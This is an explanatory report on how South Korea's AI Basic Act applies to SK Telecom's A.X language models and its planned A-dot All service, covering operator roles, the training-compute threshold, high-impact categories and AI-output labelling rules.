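# SK Telecom's A.X models under Korea's AI Basic Act and the Korean AI Safety Institute

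## SK Telecom's A.X models and the Korean AI law

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, develops large language models under the name A.X and runs consumer and business services on them. Since 22 January 2026, a general statute called the AI Basic Act (in full, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust) has placed duties on companies that develop AI and on companies that offer services with it. SK Telecom does both, sometimes within a single product, so its duties under the Act depend on what it has built and what it runs.

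SK Telecom's consumer assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), has about 10 million monthly users, according to 서 (2026) in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*. The company had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June 2026 and plans to use them to spread its AI services further.

### The A.X models

On 24 July 2025 SK Telecom released A.X 3.1, a model with 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which it had trained entirely itself. Financial News' *SKT unveils independently developed 'A.X 3.1'* (2025) contrasts it with the earlier A.X 4.0, which SK Telecom made by further training existing models. A.X 3.1 reached 88% of A.X 4.0's performance on KMMLU, a test of knowledge in Korean, so SK Telecom was then giving up some quality to have a model wholly its own.

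The next two models were far bigger. A.X K1, from December 2025, has 519 billion parameters, and A.X K2, from late July 2026, has 688 billion. Both are "mixtures of experts", which contain many parallel blocks but use only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one), so total size is a poor guide to how much computation they need. *A.X-K2*, SK Telecom's model card on the download site Hugging Face, lists 256 such blocks, eight of which run for any given token, plus one that always runs. That leaves 33 billion active parameters, under 5% of the total and the same number as in K1, even though K2 is a third larger.

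SK Telecom's own tests put K2 ahead of six open models from other developers on several mathematics and Korean-language benchmarks, but it trails on some others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, K2 scored 27.8% and the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 scored 35.9%. As released, K2 handles only text, although SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, published after the first K model, had promised image understanding for the next phase, with speech and video to follow from the second half of 2026.

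Both K models have open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download, modify and redistribute the parameters or build a commercial product on them, and SK Telecom has no practical way to recall a copy. In the model card, SK Telecom describes K2 as "a foundation model, not a finished application" and advises against making it the sole or primary basis for medical, employment, legal or credit decisions. It also asks whoever deploys the model to keep a human involved in consequential decisions and to add safeguards suited to their field and country. SK Telecom can only request this, because the Apache licence does not limit the fields in which people may use the software.

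*SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨* (안, 2026) reports on an interview with Kim Tae-yoon, who runs foundation model development at SK Telecom. The company has already supplied A.X K1 to the defence ministry in three compressed versions and wants to supply K2 as well. It and two manufacturers, including KG Steel, are trying out an agent that explains the causes of production faults and suggests fixes. SK Telecom plans for K2's successor to have trillions of parameters.

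### The sovereign model project

K1 and K2 are SK Telecom's entries in the sovereign model project, a competition to build Korean foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt). The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) funds the project and eliminates teams in stages. SK Telecom leads a consortium of eight organisations, including the game company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions, Seoul National University and the research university KAIST. The consortium passed the first stage with K1, which scored 9.2 out of 10 on the benchmark of the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, and tied with LG AI Research for first place among five teams.

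Four teams competed in the second stage. On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research would go on to the third. It released the full scores nine days later, after the eliminated team, Motif Technologies, had asked for them and the others had agreed. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the breakdown:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total (of 100) |
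|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom won by 0.7 points. It came third of four on the benchmarks and second with the expert panel, but took the lead because of its scores from users, a group that combined AI professionals (15 points) with members of the public (10 points). Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results.

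This is weak evidence of legal compliance, because none of the published headings is compliance with the AI Basic Act. The nearest is the NIA benchmark, where SK Telecom had the top score in the second stage too. According to SK Telecom, that benchmark covers reliability, safety, mathematics, knowledge and the understanding of long texts. A single combined score therefore does not show how a model did on safety.

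### "AI for everyone"

On 28 August 2026, the day after the scores came out, the science ministry chose SK Telecom for a second programme. "AI for everyone" (모두의 AI) is meant to give the whole population free access to AI services built mainly on Korean models. The ministry picked three of the six consortia that applied, led by SK Telecom, the messaging company Kakao and the rival carrier KT. 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, report that the state is providing 512 Nvidia B200 processors for 2026, 256 to the top-ranked consortium and 128 to each of the others, and that it plans to pay the cost of serving the public from 2027. The ministry kept the ranking private at the applicants' request, so it is not clear from the announcement which company got the larger share.

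SK Telecom's version goes by the name A-dot All (에이닷올). People will be able to call or text a designated number, without installing an app, and have an AI answer. The plans go well beyond conversation:

- issuing 83 kinds of official certificate through the government's online portal and an identity-verification app;
- giving health information based on a person's check-ups, treatment and prescriptions, and booking hospital appointments;
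- telephoning shops and public offices on the user's behalf.

A.X K2 is the core model but will not be the only one. In an interview, Kim Ji-hoon, the head of SK Telecom's AI business, described tests of Upstage's Solar, Motif's Motif model and LG's EXAONE alongside A.X K2 (서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부*). SK Telecom intends to send each type of task to whichever model does it best.

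The service has not launched yet. The three consortia began a closed beta test on 16 October (유, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). On 2 December, the ministry announced that all three services would open on 15 December, and the companies were making final checks (김, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*).

The first release will also do less than the plans suggest. In *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, 최 and 윤 (2026) describe a general chatbot this year and specialised agents from 2027, and they connect this order with worry about the side effects of AI agents. In late November the state agency that runs the programme was still discussing privacy protection and AI safeguards with the three consortia. The price may not be settled either. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 1 December, linked by 김, President Lee Jae-myung opposes free provision and proposes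 a "data dividend".

### How the AI Basic Act came into force

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later. According to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the Assembly passed the main amendment on 31 December 2025, the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, and the Act took effect on 22 January. The amendment defined training data, created a legal basis for AI research institutes and strengthened protection for "AI-vulnerable" groups. The official text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) also lists an amending act of 1 October 2025. The Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that supplies thresholds, exceptions and procedures, took effect on the same day as the Act.

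On 20 July 2026 the government revised the decree to add detail to the January amendment. New provisions took effect the next day, requiring public institutions to consider AI products first when they buy and providing support for vulnerable groups (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). The cabinet approved the latest amendment, which reached it on 13 October (김, *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*, 2026). This amendment requires training data from government projects to go to a shared platform called AI Hub (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). That could matter to SK Telecom as a participant in such projects, but it is separate from the notices, labels and safety measures that the Act requires of companies.

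*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) surveys nine bills to amend the Act that members of the Assembly introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Two of them would affect SK Telecom directly. One would divide the labelling duty, requiring machine-readable marks from developers and visible ones from service providers. The other would require companies to set in advance what an AI agent is permitted to do, a rule that fits A-dot All fairly closely. Neither was law in August. The government prefers restraint. On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy resolved to amend existing statutes before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' current duties more than add to them. It kept open the option of fast legislation where AI misuse endangers life or basic rights (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

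The same decision confirms that the Act does not cover defence or national security, for which the committee wants a separate law. The Act therefore probably does not apply to SK Telecom's supply of K1 to the defence ministry, at least where the military uses the model for military purposes.

### Operators, users and the three categories of AI

The Act places its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". An AI development business operator develops AI and provides it to others. An AI utilisation business operator offers products or services using AI that a developer provides. SK Telecom is a development operator when it publishes A.X K2. If A-dot All passes a question to EXAONE, SK Telecom is a utilisation operator, because LG built that model. When A-dot All answers with K2, SK Telecom has both developed the model and provided the service.

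Under the Act, a user is someone who receives an AI product or service, such as a pensioner who phones A-dot All about a benefit. A company that downloads K2 and builds a customer chatbot on it is an operator with its own duties, even if it has never dealt with SK Telecom. The Act has a separate term for people whom an AI system significantly affects, whether or not they use it, such as job applicants whose applications it screens. Affected people may ask for an explanation of the outcome, as far as one is technically and reasonably possible.

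Three categories of AI trigger duties, and a single system can belong to more than one.

Generative AI produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure of its input data, and A.X K2 clearly fits this description. An operator that offers a generative AI service must tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI and must label the output.

High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in one of the areas the Act lists. These areas include health care, hiring and loan screening, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An operator must check beforehand whether its system qualifies. If it does, the operator must notify users, take safety measures that include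 human oversight, and try to assess the system's effect on basic rights.

An AI system counts as high-performance if its total training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, passes a threshold in the decree. DLA Piper lists two other conditions: the system must use cutting-edge technology, and its level of risk must be one that could significantly affect safety and basic rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk management system and report these measures to the science ministry.

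The science ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct or stop them. It also funds the development of A.X K2, ranked it first in August, and chose SK Telecom to offer it nationwide under a brand shared with the government. If A-dot All launched with inadequate labels, the ministry would have to act against a service it had selected and was paying for. This conflict of interest would exist even if every official behaved well. SK Telecom is also overseen by the Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces privacy law, and the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Both laws apply to AI services as they do to any other.

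## Deciding which duties apply to each A.X model and service

The duties that apply to the same A.X K2 model can be heavy, light or nonexistent, depending on who offers it and for what purpose. SK Telecom therefore has to determine its own role first, then check the model's training compute, and then look at how people will use the system.

### Who answers for a service built on A.X

A company can hold several roles at once, as SK Telecom does when A. answers with an A.X model. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives the example of a company that develops generative AI and also provides loan screening. That company is both a development operator and a utilisation operator, and it must meet the duties for both generative AI and high-impact AI.

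The Act does little to divide the duties between the two roles. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, written before the decree existed, pointed out that the obligations fall on both kinds of operator. In practice, the transparency duties fall on the operator in contact with the user. BizHankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*, a news report on the Act's entry into force, describes a company B that builds a service on company A's model through an API (a connection that lets B's software call a model running on A's servers). Company B has the transparency duties. By the same rule, SK Telecom has them for A. and A-dot All, and a retailer that builds its own chatbot on K2 has them for the chatbot.

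The same answer should apply even more clearly to open weights, because SK Telecom may not know who has downloaded K2, whereas an API supplier can monitor traffic and cut a customer off. SK Telecom remains a development operator, and neither Shin & Kim nor the US law firm Cooley lists an exemption for open models. But the firm that turns the weights into a service has most of the duties. If that firm retrains K2 on its own data before offering it, the firm probably becomes a development operator too.

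Under the November 2025 draft decree, a service provider counts as having met its high-impact AI duties once the developer has met them, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry wanted to avoid making two companies do the same work. This rule would not help a firm that downloads K2 today, because the firm has no completed work to rely on and would have to do its own. In the model card, SK Telecom warns that K2 has not been evaluated or certified for autonomous decisions in high-stakes fields, and that the company ran no dedicated quantitative test of bias or fairness.

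Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the ministry has put the burden in the wrong place. In Park's view, its rulemaking turned a system for protecting affected people into one that protects "users", a group that includes downstream deployers. Developers then have to protect sophisticated companies that often have more control over how the AI operates than the developers do. The presidential AI strategy council has called for amendments to fix this, so the division of duties may change.

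Until then, who has duties under the Act depends largely on the form of the deal. If SK Telecom sells a finished AI agent to a manufacturer for its staff to use, SK Telecom is the operator, and the manufacturer is probably a user with no duties under the Act. If the manufacturer's own engineers download K2 and build the same agent for internal use, SK Telecom has no part in the service. It is then doubtful that anyone is a utilisation operator, because the manufacturer does not offer the agent to anyone else.

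### The compute threshold for high-performance AI

Article 32, the Act's safety duty for high-performance AI, applies only to systems whose training took a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). According to Shin & Kim, a system must also meet the conditions on cutting-edge technology and on widespread effects on fundamental rights before its operator has to manage risks and report to the science ministry.

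SK Telecom has published enough to check its models against the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The factor of 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four per active parameter. For a mixture of experts, the formula counts only active parameters because the other blocks are not used for that token.

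SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 10 trillion training tokens for K1. The company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 8.5 trillion for K2, including 8.2 trillion in pre-training, the long first phase on general text.

| | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 33 billion | 33 billion |
| Training tokens | about 10 trillion | about 8.5 trillion |
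| Estimated compute (operations) | 1.98 × 10²⁴ | 1.68 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the 10²⁶ threshold | 2.0% | 1.7% |

A model with 33 billion active parameters would need about 505 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly 59 times as many as K2 had. The older A.X 3.1, with 34 billion parameters, would need about 490 trillion.

The estimate leaves out several things. The largest that we can calculate from K2's technical report is recomputation. To save memory, SK Telecom discarded intermediate results during K2's training and recalculated them when needed, which amounts to a second forward pass. That raises the 6 in the formula to about 8 and K2's total to about 2.2 × 10²⁴.

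In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training rewards the better ones, so generating the answers adds to the compute used. K2's reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts with 16 answers each. Even if every answer had filled the 128,000-token context SK Telecom trained the model on, generating the answers and learning from them would have added only about 5 × 10²² operations, or 3%.

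The formula also omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, to run trials on smaller models, and to generate synthetic training data with other models. It is unclear how much of this the ministry would count, but the omitted compute would have to be 58 times the main estimate for K2 to reach the threshold.

The hardware figures also suggest that K1 and K2 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SK Telecom planned to train K1 on 1,024 Nvidia H200 processors for 75 days, using about 2.55 × 10²⁴ operations. The processors ran slower than planned, so the company increased their number to 1,536 after several days. If all 1,536 had run for the full 73 days of training at the highest speed given in the technical report, the total would have been about 2.9 × 10²⁴. SK Telecom trained K2 on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 processors for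 about 70 days. Each B200 would have had to run more than 100 times as fast as K1's H200s did at their best for the total to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time.

So Article 32 does not apply to K1 or K2, and there is no need to check the other two conditions. K2 is also well below the EU's threshold for the largest models, which the ministry gives as 10²⁵ FLOPs.

A.X 4.0 is harder to classify because a cumulative count should presumably include the compute used to train the existing models SK Telecom built it on. K2 does not have this problem because SK Telecom trained it from scratch.

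The planned successor to K2 will have trillions of parameters, but that alone would not bring it under Article 32. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than a fifth of the threshold. A model trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, would need almost 2 trillion *active* parameters to cross it.

Training compute is also a poor measure of what these models can do. By the estimate above, K2 took less compute than K1, yet SK Telecom reports that K2 scored 45.8% on the mathematics benchmark Apex, compared with 1.0% for K1. Better data and methods can make a model much more capable without bringing it closer to Article 32's compute threshold.

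### What makes a system high-impact

High-impact AI depends on use, so a model of any size can qualify. CSET's translation of the Act lists ten areas, grouped here by subject:

- energy supply, drinking water production, and nuclear materials and facilities;
- health care services, and medical devices including digital ones;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessment;
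- the operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
- decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service;
- the assessment of children from early childhood to secondary education.

The government can add areas to the list by decree. Even in a listed area, the possible effect on people must also be significant. Under the draft decree, the factors for judging significance include the area of use, the effect on basic rights, how severe and frequent the harm could be, and features specific to the field. The science ministry planned to settle the criteria for each field with the ministry responsible for it.

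The main dispute is about human involvement. BizHankook reports that some people in and around the industry want to count a system as high-impact only when no human intervenes in the final decision, while others would include every algorithm that could infringe basic rights. The government's best-known example fits the narrower view. Digital Today reports that the government counts vehicles at Level 4 or above, meaning fully autonomous driving, as high-impact.

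The text of the Act favours the broader view. Its definition of high-impact AI does not mention autonomy, and the Act requires operators of high-impact AI to have people manage and supervise the system. That requirement would be odd if human involvement were enough to take a system out of the category. A narrower reading is still possible, since supervising a system differs from making each decision oneself, but a company that relies on a human sign-off to escape the high-impact duties is taking a legal risk.

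### What the high-impact rules require

Article 33 requires the operator to do the advance check, but asking the science ministry to confirm the result is optional. An operator that is unsure may send the ministry a description of the service. Under the draft decree, the ministry normally has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30 days if it gives written reasons.

If the system is high-impact, Article 34 applies. Shin & Kim lists the measures that the operator must take:

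- set up and run a risk management plan;
- prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the AI;
- set up and run measures to protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the system;
- document these measures and keep the records for five years.

The explanation has to cover the system's results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. A firm building on K2 would depend on SK Telecom for that overview. In the model card, SK Telecom names the main public datasets and describes the mix of languages, but it does not list every smaller web source, and it keeps its own Korean web collection private. That may be enough for an overview, though not for tracing an unfair result to its source.

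The operator must also post the main points of its risk and explanation plans, its user protection measures, and the names and contact details of the human supervisors. It can post these on its website or at its premises, and it may leave out trade secrets.

Article 35, on impact assessment, is much weaker. Cooley describes it as a duty to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using high-impact AI in a product or service. Government bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed, which gives companies seeking public contracts an incentive to do the assessment. SK Telecom has more reason than most companies to do one because it builds K2 and A-dot All under state programmes.

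Breaking Article 34 can lead to a corrective order, and ignoring the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$21,000). The fine is small for a company of SK Telecom's size. An order would matter more, since the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. The duties already apply, but neither an order nor a fine is likely for now, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

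### Which A.X services could be high-impact

Neither SK Telecom nor the ministry has publicly identified any A.X model or service as high-impact AI. This does not settle whether any of them is, because Shin & Kim mentions no duty to publish a review that finds a system *not* to be high-impact. If SK Telecom did classify a service as high-impact, the posting duty should make that public.

**A general chatbot.** Conversation with A. falls outside the listed areas. A user may ask it about a symptom or a loan, but answering such a question differs from running a health service or deciding who gets credit. The ordinary chatbot that SK Telecom plans to open to the public on 15 December therefore probably counts only as generative AI.

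**A factory assistant.** The agent that SK Telecom is testing with KG Steel and another manufacturer explains production faults and suggests fixes. Manufacturing is not on the Act's list of high-impact areas, so this agent is probably not high-impact either. It could become high-impact if a power company or waterworks used it to help run a plant, because a bad suggestion could interrupt an essential supply.

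SK Telecom is not known to offer a loan-screening or hiring tool on A.X, but a bank or recruitment firm could already build one on K2. The Act names both uses, and a tool that scored or rejected applicants would almost certainly be high-impact. Whether a tool that only summarised applications for a human reader would also be high-impact depends on how the dispute about human involvement is resolved.

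The draft decree's guidance on impact assessment uses hiring as an example. The operator would name job seekers as the affected group and equality as the right at stake, and describe how recruiters use the results. It would also explain how it measures discrimination, how it prevents harm and compensates people, and what it will improve. SK Telecom did no dedicated bias testing on K2, so the operator of a tool built on the model would have to measure discrimination from scratch. SK Telecom's advice against relying on K2 for such decisions helps show that the company did not intend these uses, but it does not make a bank's tool any less high-impact.

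The health functions in A-dot All are the strongest candidates among SK Telecom's own plans. The Act's health entry covers systems for "providing and using health care services", and A-dot All is meant to give personal health information and book hospital appointments. Booking alone seems harmless, but a wrong answer to a personal health question could lead someone to misread a prescription and come to serious harm. SK Telecom could reply that the service only provides information and that doctors still decide on treatment, but users may act on that information before they see a doctor.

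SK Telecom would do well to ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation before it adds this function. It should have time, because the specialised agents are not due until 2027. If the function also counted as a digital medical device, medical law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, would apply too. The ministry intended that a company meeting equivalent duties under such a law would not have to meet them twice.

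In finance and public services, the classification depends on whether the AI informs people or makes decisions about them. An assistant that explains how two loans differ is probably outside the category, while one that works out whether the caller may have a loan is probably inside it. If A-dot All only passes a request for an official certificate to the government portal, the public body still makes the decision. If the assistant itself judged whether a caller qualified for a benefit, it would be doing what the Act lists under public decisions.

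### The defence ministry's versions of K1

The defence exclusion in Article 4 is narrow. Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI* describes it as covering AI "developed and used exclusively" for defence or security, as designated by decree. The science ministry's release on the draft decree mentions only AI *used* solely for those purposes. This difference matters for K1 because SK Telecom developed it as a general-purpose model and released it to everyone.

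If use alone decides whether the Act applies, the three compressed versions that SK Telecom supplied to the defence ministry are outside it as long as they are used only for defence work. If development counts too, SK Telecom would have to argue that the compressed versions are separate systems made for the military, which is plausible but less certain. Either way, the Act still covers the public release of K1.

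The exclusion also depends on the task, because the decree specifies which work counts as defence and national security. Analysing military intelligence should qualify easily. Screening applicants for a civilian office job at the defence ministry might not, and hiring is one of the high-impact areas. SK Telecom therefore needs to know what the military will use a model for before it can conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

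## Telling users and labelling AI output

Few of SK Telecom's A.X services are likely to count as high-impact AI, but nearly all of them use generative AI, so Article 31, the Act's transparency article, is the part the company has to satisfy every day. Transparency is also the subject that draws the most questions about the Act. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that it accounted for 212 of the 461 online queries that the science ministry's support desk for the Act had received by late September.

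### What Article 31 requires

The first paragraph of Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI. They can do so in the terms of use or a contract, on the screen, or on a notice where they provide the service.

The second paragraph requires the output of a generative AI service to carry a label showing that generative AI made it. A clause in the terms of use can therefore satisfy the first paragraph but not the second.

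The third paragraph requires the operator to disclose the AI origin of synthetic sound, images and video that are hard to tell from the real thing. The disclosure must be clearly recognisable to users, taking into account their age, physical abilities and social circumstances. If the output is an artistic or creative work, the operator may place the disclosure where it does not spoil the work. Korean officials and lawyers call the output covered by this paragraph "deepfakes", but under the wording it does not have to imitate a real person. A photorealistic picture of a street that does not exist would probably count.

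All three duties fall on the company that delivers the service to the user. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) gives the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. The YouTuber is a user and has no duties under the Act. The same applies to an A. customer who posts an AI-generated picture online.

### The exceptions

The 2025 draft decree contained three exceptions, according to comments submitted to the ministry by CCIA (2025), a technology industry association. The duties would not apply where the use of AI is already obvious, where the operator uses the system only for its own internal work, or in other cases the minister defines according to the product's nature and use. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook confirms that the first two exceptions exist under the law now in force (이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*).

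SK Telecom would be unwise to rely on the first. Someone who opens a chatbot app probably knows what it is, but the name "A." doesn't show that the service uses AI, and a person who dials A-dot All and hears a natural voice may take it for a call-centre worker. A notice takes only one sentence, so SK Telecom would gain little by arguing that nobody needed it.

The internal exception should cover SK Telecom's own staff when they use A.X to draft documents. It probably does not cover an agent that the company sells to a manufacturer, because that is a service to a customer. Sharing a tool with other companies in the SK group is less clear, because affiliates are separate legal entities. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, has asked the ministry to treat secure sharing among affiliates as internal use, as 박 reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). The request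 suggests that companies cannot yet count on that reading.

### How the guidelines divide output

The ministry issued transparency guidelines as the Act took effect and released a revised version on 27 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. Their requirements depend on whether output stays inside the service or leaves it, as Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* explains.

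While the output stays inside, the operator may put the label either on the output or somewhere in the interface. Shin & Kim describe what this means for three types of service that resemble parts of A.:

- A chat service can show a notice at the start or keep a logo in the chat window. It can also state on the screen that an AI model is generating the content, or put that in a tooltip if space is short.
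- A voice assistant can give its notice in speech or on-screen text before use, and does not have to repeat it at each request.
- A productivity tool, such as one that helps draft documents, needs a logo in its interface and a notice before use, but no label on each output.

Output that a user downloads or shares must itself carry a label, since a label in the interface is no longer enough. The operator can use a mark that people can see or hear, or a machine-readable one, such as metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content) or an invisible watermark (a pattern that software can detect). If the mark is machine-readable, the operator must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Deepfakes must carry a mark that people can see or hear.

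| Exported output | Mark people can perceive | Machine-readable mark, with one notice | If it could pass for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | Line in the document header | File metadata | Third paragraph does not cover text |
| Image | Logo in the image | Watermark or metadata | Visible mark required |
| Video | Logo, or notice at the start | Watermark or metadata | Visible mark throughout |
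| Audio | Short statement at the start | Watermark or metadata | Audible statement required |

A weakness of machine-readable marking is that the notice goes to the person downloading the file, who almost certainly knows that AI made it. Anyone who receives the file later won't see or hear a notice unless their software checks for the mark.

The guidelines sort services by type and do not deal with A. specifically, so applying them to SK Telecom takes some inference.

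### A text answer in the A. app

SK Telecom provides the app, so it has to give users advance notice and label the answers, even when another company's model generates them. It can put the notice in the terms or on the screen, and it can label the answers using any of the methods for chat services. A statement above the chat box, visible before the first question, would probably satisfy both duties, though this is an inference because the guidelines treat the two separately.

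A new user could check for both disclosures in a few minutes. The advance notice is missing if neither the sign-up terms nor the opening screens mention generative AI, and the output label is missing if the chat window has no notice, logo or tooltip.

A-dot All is meant to work by text message, where labelling is harder because a plain message has no surrounding interface to display a logo. The safest approach would be to disclose the AI wherever SK Telecom advertises the number and again at the top of the first reply.

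If A. saves an answer as a document, SK Telecom can put the label in the header, or use metadata and show a notice. Shin & Kim list no method for a paragraph that the user copies into a message. SK Telecom could add a line to text sent through a share button, but it has little control over manual copying or screenshots. Jeong Ho-sun, a lawyer at the firm Yoon & Yang, argued in August that requiring labels on whole screenshots of video games would be excessive, because taking one is incidental to playing. 문 (2026), in *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"⋯법조계 대답은*, reports Jeong's advice to give a general notice in the game and keep internal logs of AI use. The argument applies fairly well to screenshots of a chat, but it is one lawyer's opinion and does not bind the ministry.

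### A call summary

If A. summarises a phone call for a customer, the summary is new text from a language model, so SK Telecom must give advance notice and label the result. The closest match in the guidelines is probably the productivity tool. If so, a notice when the customer turns the feature on and a logo on the summary screen would be enough, and each summary would not need its own label.

SK Telecom could also print "AI-generated summary" above every summary. The law probably doesn't require this, but it would help a customer who relies on the summary weeks later for a price or an appointment. It would also cover summaries that customers forward. If A. exports a summary as a file, the file needs its own label. A labelling failure would show up first in these files, which would read like the customer's own notes and have no label in the header or metadata.

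The other person on the call does not receive the service, so they are not a user, and Article 31 gives them no right to know that an AI is summarising what they say. Privacy law determines whether SK Telecom may process their words.

If A. also showed a fraud-risk score for the call, it would be less clear whether the score needed a label. The Act's broad definition of generative AI might cover predictive systems that produce scores, and the Federation of Korean Industries wants the ministry to exclude them. The summary would need a label even under the federation's narrower definition, which covers AI intended to create text, pictures or video.

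### An AI voice that telephones a restaurant

SK Telecom plans to have A-dot All make calls for its users, for example to book a restaurant table. The user requests the call, but a restaurant employee hears the synthetic voice. SK Telecom can easily notify the user, either on screen before the call or by voice if the request came by phone.

The law is much less clear about the employee. The third paragraph of Article 31 requires the operator to make clear to "users" that realistic sound is AI-generated, but the restaurant did not ask for the service, so its employee may not count as a user. Read literally, the article might allow SK Telecom not to tell the employee, as long as the customer knew.

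There are good reasons not to rely on that reading. The voice reaches someone outside the service, which is what the stricter rules for exported output cover. If a phone call counts as export and the voice could pass for a person's, SK Telecom has to use an audible label. Metadata would be useless in any case, because an employee on the phone cannot read it.

So the sensible choice is to open every call with a sentence such as "This is an AI assistant calling on behalf of a customer." Shin & Kim's account of the audio rules suggests that a short statement at the start is enough. The rule that lets voice assistants skip repeated notices does not help here, because it assumes the listener made the request, and the employee may be hearing the service for the first time.

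A recording of the call would show whether SK Telecom had done this. If the voice booked the table and hung up without mentioning AI, the company would have to rely on the literal reading. It could ask the ministry's support desk first. According to Digital Today, the desk keeps consultations confidential and offers anonymous advice.

### An image or audio file that the user downloads

A.X K2 produces only text, so any picture or sound file from SK Telecom's services has to come from another model. SK Telecom must still label that file if it provides the service.

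SK Telecom may label a cartoon with either a visible logo or an invisible mark and a notice at download. A picture that could pass for a photograph needs the visible mark. It is hard to tell the two apart automatically for every picture users request. Putting a visible logo on all of them avoids the problem, but also marks pictures that don't need it.

Audio works the same way. A plainly artificial jingle could carry an inaudible watermark, with a text notice when the user saves it. Synthetic speech can now often pass for a human voice, so a spoken notice at the start is the safer default for any audio with words.

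An inspector can find failures by opening the downloaded file outside the app. A photorealistic image with no visible mark breaks the rules, whatever its metadata contains. A cartoon with no visible mark may still comply, so the inspector would have to look for a machine-readable mark and check that the user saw a notice. SK Telecom is not in breach if someone later crops the visible mark out. Shin & Kim note that the Act gives no basis for penalising anyone other than an operator for removing a mark during distribution.

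According to 안, one of the bills introduced this summer would exempt output from labelling where AI only assisted with simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Until it passes, an operator should assume that a photograph with an AI-generated background needs a label.

### What SK Telecom is known to do

Asia Business Daily reports that SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics put perceptible watermarks on their AI-generated images. Google, OpenAI and Meta use imperceptible ones, based either on their own methods or on C2PA, an international standard for recording a file's origin. SK Telecom's approach is more cautious, and if its mark is clear and stays on the file after download, it should satisfy the rules for both ordinary images and deepfakes.

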